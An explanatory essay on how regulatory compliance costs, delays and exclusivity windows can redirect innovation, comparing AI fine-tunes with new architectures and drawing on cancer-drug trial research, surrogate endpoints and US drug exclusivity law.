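# How Compliance Costs Influence Which AI Systems Developers Build

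## How a compliance cost can change what gets built

A compliance cost is the money, staff time, delay and uncertainty that a rule adds to a project. Governments impose such costs on makers of drugs, aircraft and medical devices, and have begun to impose them on AI developers by requiring them to test a model, document it, or get permission before releasing it. People usually worry that these costs reduce how much an industry innovates. The costs can also change what kinds of products it develops, because the same rule may cost more for one kind than for another.

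An AI developer that wants a better model for answering medical questions, for example, can further train an existing model that someone has already assessed, or design a new model and train it from scratch. Some rules require a short notice to a regulator for the first option and a full assessment for the second, while others require the same paperwork for both. People disagree about whether such differences push developers toward small modifications, and whether that would make the public any safer.

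### From fine-tune to new architecture

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a general-purpose model. They start with pre-training, usually the largest stage, in which they train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad general knowledge. Next comes post-training, which includes fine-tuning. The developer trains the base model further on narrower material, such as radiological images, or rewards it for good answers. The resulting model is also called "a fine-tune". In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, says that pre-training supplies knowledge and post-training makes it accessible.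 A fine-tune therefore inherits most of its knowledge from its base model, and presumably some of the base's faults.

A model's architecture is its basic design, which determines how it processes information regardless of its training data. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for interpreting the rest.

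An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. Under licensing, no one may make or release a product until an authority has approved it. A law can require an evaluation without requiring a license. The developer must then run the test but still decides whether to release the model.

Building a leading AI system from scratch costs far more than fine-tuning an existing model. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that building one now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a two-hour fine-tune of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, that used about $3 of chip time. That figure excludes the engineers' labour, which the original study rated as high effort but did not price, so it shows only how low the computing cost can be.

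Most of the money spent developing a new model goes to work done before its final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that final runs accounted for about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Its estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 23% and 12%. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. A developer trying a new architecture has to pay for much of this exploration, while one fine-tuning someone else's model benefits from exploration already done.

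Many real products fall between the two routes, though. A developer can pre-train a new model on an old architecture, or change one component and keep the rest. Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the final model's training compute (the arithmetic operations spent on training) came from the base, with the rest coming from Cursor's own training. Whether Composer 2 counts as a fine-tune or a mostly new model therefore depends on whether it is judged by its starting point or by its compute. In May 2026 Cursor announced a successor on the same base, and said it was also training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the compute. Any rule that treats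 modified and new models differently has to draw a line somewhere in this range, as the European Union's rules for AI models do.

### Money, delay and uncertainty

The most visible burden is the fee or workload that comes with each release. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, cite one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system, and another that it could take up to 17% of a system's total expense. Both figures are second-hand and are upper limits. A cost of €400,000 is well under one per cent of a development budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, but it could be most of the budget for a cheap fine-tune.

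Banking offers a precedent for how a fixed compliance workload affects small products. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article that mostly defends regulation, concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised compliance costs at 90% of small banks. Many of them stopped offering mortgage products and credit lines.

Delay is a separate burden, because the developer loses sales even when the regulator charges nothing. In software, delay can hurt small updates more than ambitious projects, although a model of drug development, where patents run down during clinical trials, supports the opposite pattern. Joshua Levine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025) to rules that would require fresh approval whenever a developer alters a model or puts it to a new task.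 Levine argues for lighter regulation generally, but the point about alterations holds regardless, because a company that ships small changes every few weeks would wait far more often than one that ships a new model every two years. Marino and Lane add that a system is likely to have changed by the time human assessors finish assessing it.

Developers may also be uncertain about what the regulator will accept. A developer may spend money and months on compliance, then learn that the regulator wants a kind of test nobody has designed yet. This uncertainty should weigh more on new architectures, because the maker of a fine-tune can point to the base model's assessment and argue about the differences, while the maker of an unfamiliar system has no such precedent. Some uncertainty affects all developers, such as the uncertainty Levine expects from American states adopting different rules.

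### How much research, and which research

Economists distinguish the level of research (how much people do) from its direction (how they divide it among possible projects). A compliance cost can lower the level if it makes a project no longer worth funding, so the developer drops it and the money leaves the industry. It can also change the direction if the developer spends the same money on a different project. Often it will do some of both.

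Some models isolate the second effect. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) assumes a fixed pool of scientists who split their effort between two architectures, so a policy can move them from one to the other but cannot change their number. In *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021), researchers move between lines of work until joining any active line is worth the same. If one line becomes more burdensome, some of its researchers leave until the values are equal again. AI development falls somewhere between these models and one in which the whole budget can shrink, because skilled staff and chips move fairly easily from one kind of AI model to another, but investors can also take their money elsewhere.

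A rule that changes what developers build may do no harm, since the direction they would have taken without it may have been poor. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, show that unregulated competition can make research too timid, because firms race for easy projects of lower value, or too radical, because firms take on difficult projects to keep more of the proceeds. Rough estimates in Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) suggest that the direction of innovation is substantially distorted in industrial automation, health care and energy. A rule that pushes AI developers toward modifications might correct such an error or make it worse.

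### A worked example

Suppose a fine-tune is worth 20 to its developer and costs 10, while a new architecture is worth 150 and costs 100. These numbers and the charges below are invented. The return on each unit spent is the value divided by the cost.

| Compliance charge | Fine-tune | New architecture | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 10 = 2.0 | 150 / 100 = 1.5 | Fine-tune |
| 10 on each | 20 / 20 = 1.0 | 150 / 110 = 1.36 | New architecture |
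| 10% of cost (1 and 10) | 20 / 11 = 1.82 | 150 / 110 = 1.36 | Fine-tune |
| 1 and 30 | 20 / 11 = 1.82 | 150 / 130 = 1.15 | Fine-tune |

The uniform charge doubles the cost of the fine-tune but adds only a tenth to the cost of the new architecture, so the new architecture now has the higher return. (With these numbers, any uniform charge above about 3.85 has this effect.) The fine-tune now only breaks even, so a slightly higher charge would end it and reduce the amount of research. A charge proportional to cost lowers both returns but keeps their order. In the last row, the charge is thirty times higher for a project that costs ten times as much, and the fine-tune's original lead grows. Whether compliance costs favour incremental work therefore depends on how steeply the charge rises with novelty.

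Trade economists call the effect of a flat charge the Alchian-Allen theorem. A flat shipping charge makes expensive apples cheaper relative to ordinary ones, so growers ship the good apples. Hummels and Skiba (2003), in *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, extend the theorem by letting the freight charge vary with the good's price raised to a power. At a power of zero the charge is flat and favours the more expensive good, at one it is proportional to price and doesn't affect the mix, and above one it favours the cheaper good. They tested this on the 1994 imports of six countries, across more than five thousand categories of goods. Doubling the shipping cost raised the average price of the goods shipped, before freight, by 80 to 141%, whereas tariffs, which scale with price, lowered it. This is strong evidence that the shape of a charge changes the mix of goods people buy. Applying it to what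 developers choose to build is an analogy, and nobody has run the equivalent test for AI models.

Gould and Segall identified a weakness in the theorem, arguing that a third good undermines the result because buyers can stop buying apples altogether. Borcherding and Silberberg (1978) take up this objection in a paper also titled *Shipping the Good Apples Out*. AI developers have third options too, such as improving the software around an existing model or selling in a country without the rule.

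A more basic objection is that the ranking depends on using a ratio. If we subtract cost from value instead, the new architecture comes out ahead in every row, by 50 to 10 without a charge, by 40 to 0 with the uniform one, and by 20 to 9 in the last. A uniform charge takes the same amount from each project, so it cancels out of any comparison between options that the developer would still pursue, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* notes for common fixed costs. The ratio is the right measure only where money, chips or staff are scarce and the developer can fill the budget with many small projects. With 100 to spend and no charge, ten fine-tunes yield 200 and one architecture yields 150. With 110 to spend and the uniform charge, five fine-tunes yield 100 and the architecture still yields 150.

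The leading companies do seem to face scarcity. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it prioritized post-training, which gave better returns at the margin, and because a larger base model would have run into limits on time and on compute for experiments. It is less safe to assume a supply of equally good fine-tunes, since the tenth fine-tune is unlikely to be worth as much as the first.

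Delay and uncertainty also lower a project's return, but they do so by reducing its value rather than raising its cost. If waiting cuts the value of the new architecture from 150 to 125, its return falls to 1.25, the same as with a fee of 20. If the developer sees a 70% chance of approval, the expected value is 105 and the return is 1.05, the same as with a fee of about 43. Uncertainty about approval can therefore lower the return more than any plausible fee. Charging both projects the same fee makes the new architecture relatively more attractive, but cutting both projects' values by the same percentage does not, because both returns fall in proportion.

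### What to ask of each case

A burden may have changed what companies built in cases involving drugs, medical devices, aircraft, labour law and chip exports. The first of two questions to ask about each case is whether the burden redirected work at all.

The number of incremental products released after a rule takes effect can't show whether the rule caused them, because developers also do incremental work for other reasons. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains had come from post-training alone. SemiAnalysis attributes this to pre-training problems that OpenAI later fixed. The balance between pre-training and post-training has since shifted again. Raschka cites OpenAI's own measurements, which show its base models still improving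 through GPT-6.2 Astra. Attributing the long run of models built on GPT-4o to regulation would have been a mistake. A convincing case that a rule changed what developers build needs to compare the companies it covers either with similar companies it doesn't cover or with themselves before the rule.

Who bears the compliance cost also matters. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats the maker of a general model and the firm that fine-tunes it as separate players who respond to each other. In such a market, a duty on the model's maker can change how much work the fine-tuning firm does.

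The ratios above don't measure safety, and a charge can favour the less safe product as easily as the safer one. In an article, the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, uses the Alchian-Allen theorem to argue that a fixed-rate excise tax can encourage more dangerous behaviour by making the stronger product relatively cheaper.

Gans gives an example from nuclear power, where early heavy-water reactors had lower running costs than light-water ones and probably better safety prospects. Light-water designs won because the developers of nuclear submarines had chosen them, and private companies followed that investment into civilian power. Most countries then stayed with light-water reactors, which had the head start.

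Gans's model also supports a real argument for favoring the familiar design, because people learn whether a technology does harm mainly by using it. Suppose each of two architectures starts with a 20% chance of being harmful. If half the economy adopts one of them and no harm appears, its chance of being harmful falls to about 11%. If the whole economy adopts it and no harm appears, the chance falls to zero. The unused architecture stays at 20%. On those assumptions, the familiar design is the better bet, even though there is no new reason to think the other one is dangerous. The argument holds only if harm can be detected in use and, for a fine-tuned model, only if the base model's record applies to the modified version.

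## Long clinical trials and missing cancer drugs

Cancer research offers one of the best measurements of how delay changes what companies develop. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, asked why companies develop many drugs for patients with advanced cancer but very few that treat cancer early or prevent it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a drug before a company can sell it, had approved eight new lung cancer drugs in the previous five years, all for the most advanced form of the disease. One of these, Avastin, extended late-stage patients' survival from an estimated 10.3 months to 12.3. The FDA had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer.

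Survival gains of about two months remain common. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* reports a median gain of 2.1 months in trials that used survival as a main outcome, for drugs approved between 2006 and January 2025.

Preventing cancer may be scientifically harder than treating it, or dying patients may be willing to pay more for treatment. Budish and colleagues proposed another reason, that companies can finish testing a drug for late-stage cancer much sooner.

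### Why healthier patients mean longer trials

To win approval for a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that patients who take it live longer than patients who don't. It can't show this until enough patients have died for a difference to appear, so the trial has to run much longer if most patients would live for another decade than if most would die within two years.

Two trials of prostate cancer treatments, both published in 2011, illustrate the difference. The first tested a treatment for metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body. About 20% of patients with this form survive for five years. Researchers followed patients for a median of 12.8 months, found a gain of 3.9 months of life, and completed the trial in 3 years. The second tested a treatment for localized cancer, which has not spread and which about 80% of patients survive for five years. Researchers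 followed these patients for a median of 9.1 years and also found a significant improvement in survival, but the trial took 18 years. Cougar Biotechnology, a private company, paid for the 3-year trial, while the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for the 18-year one.

### What delay costs the company and what it costs patients

The commercialization lag is the time between inventing a product and being able to sell it. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies almost always file for one before clinical trials begin, because a rival might otherwise file first. Trials therefore use up part of the patent's term. A 3-year lag leaves 17 years of protected sales, and an 18-year lag leaves 2.

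Budish and colleagues modeled this with two quantities. Effective monopoly life (EML) is the expected number of years in which the company can sell the drug without competition from copies. Effective total life (ETL) is the expected number of years in which the drug is useful to anyone. Later years count for less in both.

EML = p[(ηδ)^t_comm − (ηδ)^t_patent] / (1 − ηδ)

ETL = pδ^t_comm / (1 − δ)

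The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the probability that the drug succeeds in its trials.
- t_comm is the commercialization lag, in years from the invention.
- t_patent is the length of the patent, also in years from the invention.
- δ is the weight society gives to a year of use compared with the year before. It equals γ/(1 + r), where γ is the yearly chance that nothing better replaces the drug and r is the discount rate.
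- η is the company's patience compared with society's. At 1 they are equally patient, and a value below 1 represents short-termism.

The formula for EML applies when the lag is shorter than the patent. Otherwise EML is zero, on the assumption that copies wipe out the company's profit as soon as the patent ends. In the table, p is 1, δ is 0.9 and the patent lasts 20 years. The company is as patient as society except in the last column.

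| Lag | ETL | EML | EML/ETL | EML/ETL if η = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.29 | 6.07 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 10 years | 3.49 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 18 years | 1.50 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Society also loses when a drug arrives late, so even a government that cared only about patients would put some quick projects ahead of slow ones. Delay alone therefore doesn't show that companies are choosing badly. The distortion is that delay reduces a drug's value to the company more than its value to society, which is why the ratio of EML to ETL falls. When the lag grows from 3 to 18 years, the drug's value to society falls to about a fifth, but its value to the company falls to about a twentieth. If both fell to a fifth, the lag would give the company no reason to rank projects differently from society.

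A company develops a drug if EML multiplied by the drug's yearly profit covers the development cost, while society benefits from developing it if ETL multiplied by its yearly social value does. Suppose two drugs each cost 10 to develop. One has a 3-year lag and earns 2 a year, the other has an 18-year lag and earns 12 a year, and each is worth as much to patients as it earns. The quick drug is worth 14.6 to society and 12.1 to the company. The slow drug is worth 18.0 to society but only 3.4 to the company, so the company develops only the quick drug, even though the slow one is the better project for society.

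The problem is somewhat smaller than calculated, because the model omits a 1984 law that restores up to five years of patent life to qualifying drugs. Five extra years would raise the slow drug's ratio from 0.19 to about 0.52, still well below 0.83.

### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

Nobody can observe the drugs that companies decided not to develop, but researchers can study missing cancer drugs indirectly. Doctors sort cancer patients by the organ where the cancer began and how far it has spread, and survival in each group predicts how long a trial would take. Budish and colleagues took trials from 1973 to 2011 from a National Cancer Institute registry that lists which patients each trial could enrol, and matched them to survival records from the main US cancer registry.

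| Trials for | Five-year survival | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent cancer | Poor (no figure) | 17,679 |
| Metastatic cancer | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional cancer (spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Localized cancer | About 70% | 6,083 |
| In situ cancer (not yet invasive) | Excellent (no figure) | 152 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | About 500 |

Metastatic cancer takes more years of life than localized cancer, which might justify more research, but dividing the number of trials by the years of life lost at each stage hardly changed the pattern.

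The paper then divides patients more finely, into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. A group with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 8.7% fewer trials. The figure was about 11% after adjusting for the number of patients, and about 9% after adjusting for years of life lost. The relationship was similar between stages of the same cancer and between different cancers at the same stage, and it held when metastatic cancer was excluded. It also appeared in a smaller set of FDA-approved drugs.

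### Cancers with a faster test

A correlation like this could have a cause unrelated to trial length, such as a shortage of good ideas for treating early cancer. Blood cancers provided a check because the FDA had long accepted surrogate endpoints for leukaemias and lymphomas, meaning quickly measured results used in place of the outcome that matters. In leukaemia, for example, doctors can count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether a drug has put the disease into remission, without waiting to see how long patients live. So a trial for a slow-moving blood cancer need not take much longer than one for a fast-moving type.

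Among the drug approvals that could be classified, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53% for other cancers. The comparison is therefore between heavy and moderate use of surrogates, and the difference is based on only 39 approvals.

At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, or about 59% more after adjusting for years of life lost. These figures count public and private trials together and don't measure spending. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 11% fewer trials for other cancers, but about 11% more for blood cancers.

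Among the deadliest cancers, where even a trial that waits for deaths is short, blood cancers had about as much research as other cancers. If blood cancers were simply easier to study in general, the deadliest ones should also have attracted extra trials.

From this comparison the authors made a rough estimate that cutting the lag by one year increases research by 7 to 23%.

### Who pays for slow trials

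The blood cancer comparison shows that research responds to delay, but a sensible government would respond too. To find out whether companies respond too strongly, Budish and colleagues compared private trials with public ones. As survival rose by 10 percentage points, the number of public trials fell by about 8.6% and the number of private trials by about 13%, so the private decline was half as steep again. (The authors call the difference 35%, because they express it as a share of the private decline.)

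The paper's data include about 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. Public bodies paid for essentially all of them. The exceptions are six company trials recorded as lasting more than 60 years, probably because of typing errors. The longest other private trial lasted 18.7 years, slightly less than the life of a patent.

This evidence is in some ways weaker than the blood cancer comparison. About half the trials had no recorded sponsor. Public agencies may also choose slow projects because companies neglect them. That would still point to a distortion but make its size harder to judge. SciTechDaily quoted Williams as saying that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given the incentives they face.

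Prevention should suffer most, since a prevention trial has to wait for healthy people to develop cancer. The authors looked into the history of the six prevention drugs on a list published in 2011:

| Drug | Cancer or condition | What made approval possible |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | Early bladder cancer | Public funding |
| Tamoxifen | Breast cancer | Public funding |
| Diclofenac | Skin cancer | Surrogate endpoint |
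| Celecoxib | Cancers linked to an inherited bowel condition | Surrogate endpoint |
| Photofrin | Oesophageal cancer | Surrogate endpoint |
| Cervical cancer vaccines | Cervical cancer | Surrogate endpoint |

The vaccine makers, for instance, showed that their products prevented infection with human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, and didn't have to wait to see whether cancers developed. No company had brought any of the six to market by running a long trial at its own expense.

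The count of six depends on what one includes. *Cancer chemoprevention*, a later review, also lists raloxifene, which the FDA approved for reducing breast cancer risk in 2007, and a 1970 fluorouracil cream for precancerous skin growths. Budish and colleagues did not trace either drug's history. But *Proceedings of the Indo-U.S. bilateral workshop on accelerating botanicals/biologics agent development research* supports their general point about surrogates, reporting that nearly all approved prevention agents won approval through trials that measured precancerous growths.

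### The estimate of 890,000 lost life-years

Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the deadlier and the less deadly blood cancers. For other cancers, the gains were mostly among the deadliest, according to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015). Budish and colleagues used this difference between blood cancers and other cancers to estimate how many years of life patients lost because trials for most cancers take so long.

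They measured how survival in 2003 depended on survival in 1973 for blood cancers, then applied that relationship to every other cancer to predict how survival would have improved with equally short lags. Predicted five-year survival was on average 13.2 percentage points above the actual figure. In their data, moving from no chance of surviving five years to certainty corresponded to 8.1 more years of life, so the gap came to about 1.07 years per patient (8.1 × 0.132). They repeated the calculation for each type and stage of cancer, multiplied by the number of Americans diagnosed in 2003, and got a total of about 890,000 life-years.

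At $100,000 per year of life, the loss for that one year's patients is about $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion (70,000 to 1.7 million life-years). Even this wide interval depends on the assumption that treatments for other cancers would have improved as treatments for blood cancers did if their trials had been equally fast.

The 890,000 estimate also includes the benefit of patients getting useful drugs sooner, which faster trials would provide even if companies and society ranked projects identically. It is therefore better read as a rough value for shortening the lag by any reliable means than as a measure of the distortion.

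### How far the result reaches

Differences in demand are unlikely to explain the findings. Dying patients may value treatment more than a count of patients or lost years can capture, but if that were the reason, slow-moving blood cancers should also have attracted less research, and they attracted more. A shortage of scientific ideas is harder to rule out. Blood cancers can't be easier to treat in general, because the deadliest ones attract about as much research as the deadliest cancers of other types, but the slow-moving ones could still be unusually tractable.

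The paper states that its evidence doesn't show how much of the distortion comes from patents and how much from short-termism. Either would produce the pattern. If patents never expired but companies had the η of 0.95 used in the table, the ratio of EML to ETL would still fall from 0.59 at a 3-year lag to 0.27 at 18 years. The distinction matters outside medicine because, where competitors can't easily copy a product, patents add little protection and a delay distorts the choice of projects only if companies are too impatient. This may be the closer parallel for a delayed AI release.

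The lag also isn't entirely a compliance cost, because doctors and insurers would presumably want evidence about survival even if the FDA didn't require it. The blood cancer comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the FDA's requirements, because it depends on what kind of evidence the FDA accepts.

The study supports the claim that delay changes the direction of research, but the shift it found was toward drugs that are quick to test, which are not always drugs that are only slightly new. Pembrolizumab reached patients with metastatic melanoma through a fast FDA route, and *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* includes it among the "transformative" treatments made available that way. Tamoxifen was already an approved cancer drug when a publicly funded trial showed that it could prevent breast cancer. A new kind of drug can be quicker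 to test in very ill patients than an old drug is in healthy people. Delay therefore pushes companies toward incremental products only where novel ones take longer to assess.

### Three remedies

Budish and colleagues considered three ways to correct the distortion. The government could pay for part of the research on slow projects, such as drugs for early-stage cancer. It could start a drug's patent term when the drug goes on sale. Or the FDA could accept surrogate endpoints for more diseases.

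With the numbers used above, a patent lasting 17 years from approval would leave the quick drug's ratio at 0.83 and raise the slow drug's from 0.19 to 0.83. Starting the patent term at approval would not reduce short-termism, though. Subsidies and surrogate endpoints would help whether the cause is the patent term or short-termism. Legislators have tried several changes to exclusivity, and separate studies examine how those changes affected drug research.

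"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?" focuses most on surrogate endpoints, because these also bring drugs to patients sooner. Its example is heart disease. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol as major risk factors, and later trials helped confirm that they could stand in for heart attacks and deaths. Companies could then test beta-blockers and statins by measuring blood pressure or cholesterol. The paper argues that public money was probably important, since a company that validates a surrogate pays the full cost while its rivals share the benefit.

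Their formal argument assumes a surrogate that perfectly predicts the outcome patients care about. They warn that an invalid surrogate could increase research without helping anyone live longer.

### When the faster test misleads

A measurement can track a disease without being part of what makes it deadly. For instance, blood levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but PSA doesn't cause the cancer to progress. A drug might therefore lower PSA without changing survival.

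The same surrogate can also work for one cancer and fail for another. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the American think tank Institute for Progress, gives the example of progression-free survival, the time until a tumour grows or the patient dies. This measure predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, then withdrew the approval after further studies found no effect on overall survival.

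Much of the later evidence comes from accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, which companies have often been slow to do. Of 93 cancer approvals under this route between 1992 and 2017, 37 still lacked completed follow-up studies in 2018, according to *Clinical Trials Portfolio and Regulatory History of Idelalisib in Indolent Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma*.

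*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 that had at least five years of follow-up. In 19 of them (41%), the drug had improved neither survival nor quality of life in confirmatory trials, and another 7 had no results yet. Companies had withdrawn 22% of the 46, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). Even full approval did not guarantee that a drug extended life, because 60% of the conversions to regular approval that Liu and colleagues examined again relied on surrogates.

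Other counts are similar. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022, and 34 of its 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant change in overall survival.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that accelerated approval still extended some patients' lives. It covers patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for a particular use of a drug. Only 27 approvals had evidence of longer survival, 30 had evidence of no benefit, and the effect of the other 33 was unknown. About 179,000 patients used the drugs during the early-access period and gained an estimated 76,164 years of life in total, but three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68% of the gain. The extra cost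 to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

Breast cancer approvals show how slow follow-up increases the harm from a bad surrogate. Three of the six approvals were for drugs that extended survival, and the FDA converted these to regular approval after an average of 16 months. The others took an average of 36 months to be converted or withdrawn, so most patients with early access received drugs that didn't lengthen their lives. Together, some 31,000 patients gained only 1,648 years of life, at a cost of $7.4 billion.

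Naci and colleagues measured how much patients gained by getting existing drugs sooner. Budish and colleagues were mainly interested in drugs that companies would never have developed without a faster test, which can't be identified by comparing approval dates. The smaller figure from Naci and colleagues therefore doesn't refute the earlier one. It may also understate the benefit, because they assumed no gain where survival data were missing.

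Drugs called PI3K inhibitors pose a more direct challenge to Budish and colleagues' view that the surrogates for blood cancers are valid and uncontroversial. In July 2014 the FDA approved the first of these drugs, idelalisib, for slow-growing lymphomas among other uses. In the trial of 125 lymphoma patients, 57% responded to the drug. According to *Targeting PI3Kδ in cancer*, drugs in this class produced response rates of 57 to 74%, partly by driving cancerous B cells out of the lymph nodes and spleen. Longer follow-up showed no survival advantage over the comparison treatments.

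Some of these drugs may have done harm. The FDA gave umbralisib accelerated approval for lymphoma in February 2021, but the drug left the market in June 2022 because a possible increase in the risk of death outweighed its benefits, according to *Risk of cutaneous adverse events in cancer patients treated with phosphatidylinositol‐3‐kinase inhibitors*. The maker of another, copanlisib, withdrew it in 2024 after the required trial failed to confirm a benefit, according to *Current Status of Molecularly Targeted Therapeutics in Blood Cancers*. In the Medicare estimates, patients lost years of life from the lymphoma approvals as a group.

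Surrogates save the most time in diseases like slow-growing lymphomas, where a trial that waits for deaths would take years. Mistakes also take longest to discover in these diseases. The survival gains that Budish and colleagues measured up to 2003 remain real despite later failures, but they came with the surrogates and drugs of that period. An accepted surrogate may stop predicting survival when a new class of drug works differently.

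*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* notes that the FDA has relied on surrogate endpoints for a growing share of cancer approvals, including regular approvals that require no further trial. The contrast between blood cancers and other cancers has therefore probably narrowed since the period Budish and colleagues studied.

Validating a surrogate properly takes time because researchers need many randomized trials to show that when a treatment changes the surrogate, it also changes the outcome. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. Twenty-two had no published analysis of this kind, and only three had consistently strong support. In 2013 researchers began an effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, using data from earlier trials. The FDA accepted the surrogate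 in December 2025.

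## How exclusivity windows redirect drug research

A faster test lets a drug company start selling sooner. Legislators can also change the exclusivity window, the period when the company can sell a drug without facing copies or a price set by the government. American law grants several windows of different lengths, so companies have a reason to prefer products that qualify for the longer ones.

### What each window rewards

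Unlike a patent, the other windows start when the FDA approves the drug, so a long trial doesn't shorten them. The FDA enforces them by refusing to approve copies, whereas a patent owner has to sue. A drug can have several kinds of protection at once.

| Protection | Length | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | 20 years from filing | A new and non-obvious invention, which can be a molecule, a tablet coating or a new use |
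| New chemical entity | 5 years | A drug whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved before |
| New clinical study | 3 years | A new use, dose or form of a known drug that needed a new trial |
| Orphan drug | 7 years | A new or old drug for a disease affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans |
| Biologic | 12 years | A new biologic, but not a new dose or use of an existing one |

A biologic, such as an antibody, is a large, complex medicine made in living cells. Chemists make small-molecule drugs by ordinary synthesis, and patients usually take them as pills. The boundary is partly legal, as the FDA regulates Ozempic like a small-molecule drug even though it is an injection.

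The five-year and twelve-year windows reward new molecules. The three-year window rewards reformulation, but only modestly, because rivals may still copy the original version once its own protection ends. Patents reward both new molecules and reformulations. None of these windows requires a drug to work better than existing ones. "New" in this part of the law means chemically new, even if the drug is only a small improvement for patients, so the fifth cholesterol pill of the same type gets the same five years as the first.

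### Nine years for pills, thirteen for biologics

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created another kind of window. Medicare can now negotiate the prices of some of its costliest drugs, but only after a waiting period that depends on the type of molecule. KFF's *The Effect of Delaying the Selection of Small Molecule Drugs* (2025) explains that Medicare can select a small-molecule drug for negotiation seven years after approval and a biologic after eleven. Negotiated prices take effect about two years later, so the windows last about nine and thirteen years. Critics call the difference the "pill penalty".

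A long trial removes years from the start of a drug's protected sales, as in the monopoly-life model of missing cancer drugs, while the Act reduces income near the end. *Revenue Differences Between Top-Selling Small-Molecule Drugs and Biologics in Medicare* (Vogel, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) examined sales of 153 drugs that would have met the Act's criteria between 2012 and 2022. With later sales discounted at 10.5% a year, years 10 to 13 accounted for 27% of the value of the first 13 years of worldwide sales for a small molecule and 33% for a biologic.

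Suppose Medicare accounts for a third of a drug's worldwide sales and negotiation halves the price (both figures are invented). The small molecule then loses 27% × 1/3 × 1/2, or 4.5%, of its 13-year value, and the biologic loses nothing. A small-molecule project that costs 100 and was expected to bring in 104 now brings in about 99, so the company drops it, but a project that was expected to bring in 130 still goes ahead. The push toward biologics comes from the gap between the windows. If negotiated prices reached both types after nine years, the biologic would lose slightly more, about 5.5%, which would, if anything, push companies slightly toward small molecules.

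Medicare negotiates prices for few drugs. The third round covered 15, according to *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*, a fact sheet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Thirteen of them fell under Medicare's prescription drug benefit and accounted for about 6% of its drug costs in 2025. But investors in early-stage drugs depend on a few big sellers to pay for many failures, and Medicare selects big sellers for negotiation.

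The Act affects new uses of existing drugs more than first uses, because the clock starts at the drug's first approval. *The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development*, by researchers at the National Pharmaceutical Council, notes that companies often begin follow-on trials close to the date when a drug becomes eligible for selection, or after it. If the FDA approves a second use seven years after the first, a small molecule has two years left at full price and a biologic has six. The small molecule thus gets a third as long as the biologic for the second use, compared with about 70% as long for the first. This discourages some incremental research, whereas critics expect AI rules to have the opposite effect.

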